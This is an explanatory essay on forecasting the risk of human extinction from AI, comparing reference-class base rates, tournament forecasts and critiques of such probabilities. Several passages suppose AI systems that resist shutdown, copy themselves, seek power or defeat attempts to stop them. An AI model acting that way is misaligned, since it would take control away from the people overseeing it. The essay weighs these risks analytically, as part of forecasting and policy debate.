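Freitas-Groff added estimates based on faulty products and on harmful incidents involving existing AI systems, and considered both less informative than the others. These are the results for the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

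| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Harmful AI incidents | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious product defects | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| More capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% |

The range for products is wide because the estimate depends on what counts as "serious". Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models for some fault within 50 years, but hardly anyone dies from eating recalled meat.

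Freitas-Groff puts the probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are interpreted and combined. The arithmetic mean of the estimates is about 4%, and the geometric mean, which averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.03%. To illustrate the difference, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff had to replace every zero with the next lowest estimate, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

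The right average depends on what the reference classes represent. If a forecaster thinks one class gives the true risk but doesn't know which, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a rough measurement of the same risk, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The first case seems closer here, because the classes reflect different theories of what AI is like. That favours the arithmetic mean, which is the higher of the two, provided each class deserves its weight.

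The estimates cover the first 50 years after superhuman AGI arrives, so they apply to 2070 only if superhuman AGI had arrived by about 2020. If it arrives in 2060, the relevant estimate is for the first ten years, which has an arithmetic mean of 1.0%.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, admits to being "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model, and encourages readers to adjust the results for other evidence. Extinction is also narrower than existential catastrophe, which includes humanity permanently losing control of its future. Freitas-Groff estimates the share of human resources that AI would come to control at 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. These figures are higher than those for extinction partly because several inventions have transformed the world, while none has caused human extinction. AI could control many resources without harming anyone, so the figures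 do not measure the risk of disaster.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose a comparison that suits its view, such as asteroids if they think AI is safe or mammoths if they think it is dangerous, and they soon return to arguing about AI itself. Freitas-Groff accepts that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large" but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is informative. The spread also shows what each side has to assume, since only one class in the study, the fate of the megafauna, gives a chance of extinction near or above 50%.

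Averaging makes it harder to reach a preferred answer by picking one convenient class. The equally weighted mean of the five averages in the table is 2.6%, and leaving out any one class gives between 1.6% and 3.2%. But any average lies between the extremes, so a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone could still get a low answer by adding more natural disasters to the list, or by switching to the geometric mean, which lowers the study's overall estimate more than a hundredfold. Although the averages can reveal a biased choice of class, any error that all the classes share remains.

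### What forecasters said in 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave their own probabilities. Summaries of the results differ because they report answers to different questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. For AI alone, the institute reports the following medians.

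| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In the tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Both groups thought that most catastrophes would leave more survivors than that. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that AI might destroy them as a side effect, by using up resources they need or by cooling the planet.

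Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100, and almost 90 times as likely as natural causes. But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and put the chance of that at 4%.

The estimates also varied widely around the medians. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%.

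In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1% and the median expert 6%. The same people had earlier given 0.225% and 2% without that assumption. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, which is further evidence that they disagreed mainly about what AGI would do. A superforecaster who has since become confident that AGI will arrive before 2070 should probably give a figure closer to 1% than to 0.38%.

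The survey answers are easier to compare with the reference classes, because Freitas-Groff also assumed that AGI would exist. The superforecasters' 1% lies between the study's two overall averages, and the experts' 6% is somewhat above the higher one. Both are well inside the study's full range, so we can't tell from base rates alone which group was right.

There are reasons to distrust the precise figures. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried.

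The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The two versions may also have used different examples, so the format may not explain the whole drop. Wording probably has less effect on people used to working with probabilities, but this needs testing before anyone can rely on the difference between 0.38% and 0.038%.

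### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI debated 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

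They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted extinction as such a catastrophe, along with any collapse that would keep either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

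Much of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics', so moving from one median to the other would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

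Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both are outside views, so advice to start from a base rate could not have resolved their disagreement. The sceptics were also more doubtful of theoretical arguments with several steps.

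The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Many sceptics were therefore more doubtful that disaster would come this century than that it would ever come.

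Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, which measures AI time horizons, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Such a small change is unsurprising, because if both sides already knew of a question they expected to settle the argument, they would have less reason to hold such different views now.

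### Whether the failure of past warnings should dominate

One argument for relying on base rates is that every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, or at least has not come true yet. A new prediction about AI may therefore deserve no more trust than the old ones, even if the argument for it is clever.

The record supports some discount, but its size again depends on how many failed arguments are counted. Suppose an argument would put the chance of extinction from AI at 50% if it were sound. If 91 similar arguments have failed, Jeffreys's formula gives the new one a 1 in 184 chance of being sound, and it adds about 0.27 percentage points to the risk. If only ten have failed, its chance is 1 in 22 and it adds 2.3 points. These results are close to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, but there is no evidence that either group reasoned this way.

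Opponents reply that nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to do so. Correct warnings about smaller disasters can be recorded, and some have been, including the warning that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. A fair record would include these correct warnings as well as the false alarms.

Anyone who holds this view should be able to name evidence short of extinction that would change it, since more years without a catastrophe can only lower the estimate. Theory rarely persuaded the sceptics in the collaboration, but they said they would raise their estimates if AI showed dangerous abilities in practice or sought power in harmful ways. This makes their position much easier to defend than one that dismisses each new warning because earlier ones proved wrong.

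### Whether AI is too different from earlier technologies

People who are more worried argue that earlier inventions provide little evidence about the risk from AI because the danger has different causes. Unlike a bomb or a chemical, a sufficiently capable AI system could have goals, make plans, resist being switched off and try again after failing.

This is a good reason to adjust a base rate, but its effect depends on the starting point. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by about six to get from the 3.9% for threatening inventions to the concerned group's 20%, and by about 4,600 to get there from the 0.0054% for other extinction threats. An argument that AI is different might justify the sixfold increase, but the 4,600-fold increase would require much stronger evidence, such as experiments in which AI systems consistently pursued harmful goals and defeated serious attempts to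 stop them.

If AI is too different from bombs and chemicals for their record to matter, it may also be too different from Stone Age hunters, to whom supporters of this argument like to compare it. Freitas-Groff answers that many arguments about dangerous AI rest on a claim about intelligence in general, that almost any intelligent being will seek resources and try to preserve itself. If that claim is true, the history of intelligent animals is relevant evidence. But a forecaster who accepts this has to count apes that didn't wipe out other species, not only humans who did.

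Years of experience with highly capable AI that did not seek power or avoid shutdown would be evidence against the causal argument. Concerned participants agreed that they would be less worried if nobody had found such abilities in AI by 2030. Many of the questions they found most informative involved evidence about methods for controlling AI. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence, so research that reassured one might not reassure the other.

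### Whether any number should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates, at least as a basis for government policy. They say there are three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none works for extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the record of similar drivers, but there is no close equivalent for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with data on thousands of small impacts, but no such model exists for technology and politics. The third way is personal judgment, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

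In their view, a good forecasting record does not solve the problem, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Ordinary scoring rules also barely penalise forecasters for overestimating very rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better under one common scoring rule.

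They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable, which goes too far. The number is so large because most of the forecasts concern events that are not rare. By the rule of three, if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, there is good evidence that 1% was too high. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody has 300 comparable forecasts of extinction to check.

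Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is stronger. They argue that governments must be able to justify restrictions to the people harmed by them, such as companies and researchers who would lose access to openly released AI models. A risk estimate that reasonable people can reject is a weak justification. The thousandfold range in Freitas-Groff's results supports their argument, as does the failure of the two groups in the collaboration to agree.

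A government that refuses to use a number still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and some decisions do not depend on the exact figure. When tournament participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. One sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response, because both were "too damn high". Cheap precautions may be worthwhile anywhere in the range of estimates, but expensive or unfair ones need a stronger case than a median forecast can provide.

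Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since no class is ever clearly the right one. A poorly matched class can therefore still provide weak evidence. Their objection would be weaker if researchers had a large record of incidents in which people lost control of AI, and if the incidents' severity had a stable relationship to their frequency. Such a record would be closer to the evidence on asteroids.

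### What smaller AI incidents add

In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from a record of past AI incidents, but the available database contained at most a few dozen in which AI had killed people, and probably fewer than ten. Bell-shaped curves fitted to the deaths put the annual chance of eight billion deaths at practically zero, while power laws put it between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test, and Freitas-Groff advised great scepticism about all of them.

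AI incidents up to 2026 have caused deaths and other harms, but no global catastrophe. A longer record of incidents should make it easier to estimate how often ordinary failures happen. It will be less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe if a catastrophe requires abilities that the recorded systems did not have. Incidents can also become more frequent simply because more people use AI, so forecasters should measure them relative to use, as they do when they count nuclear accidents per reactor-year.
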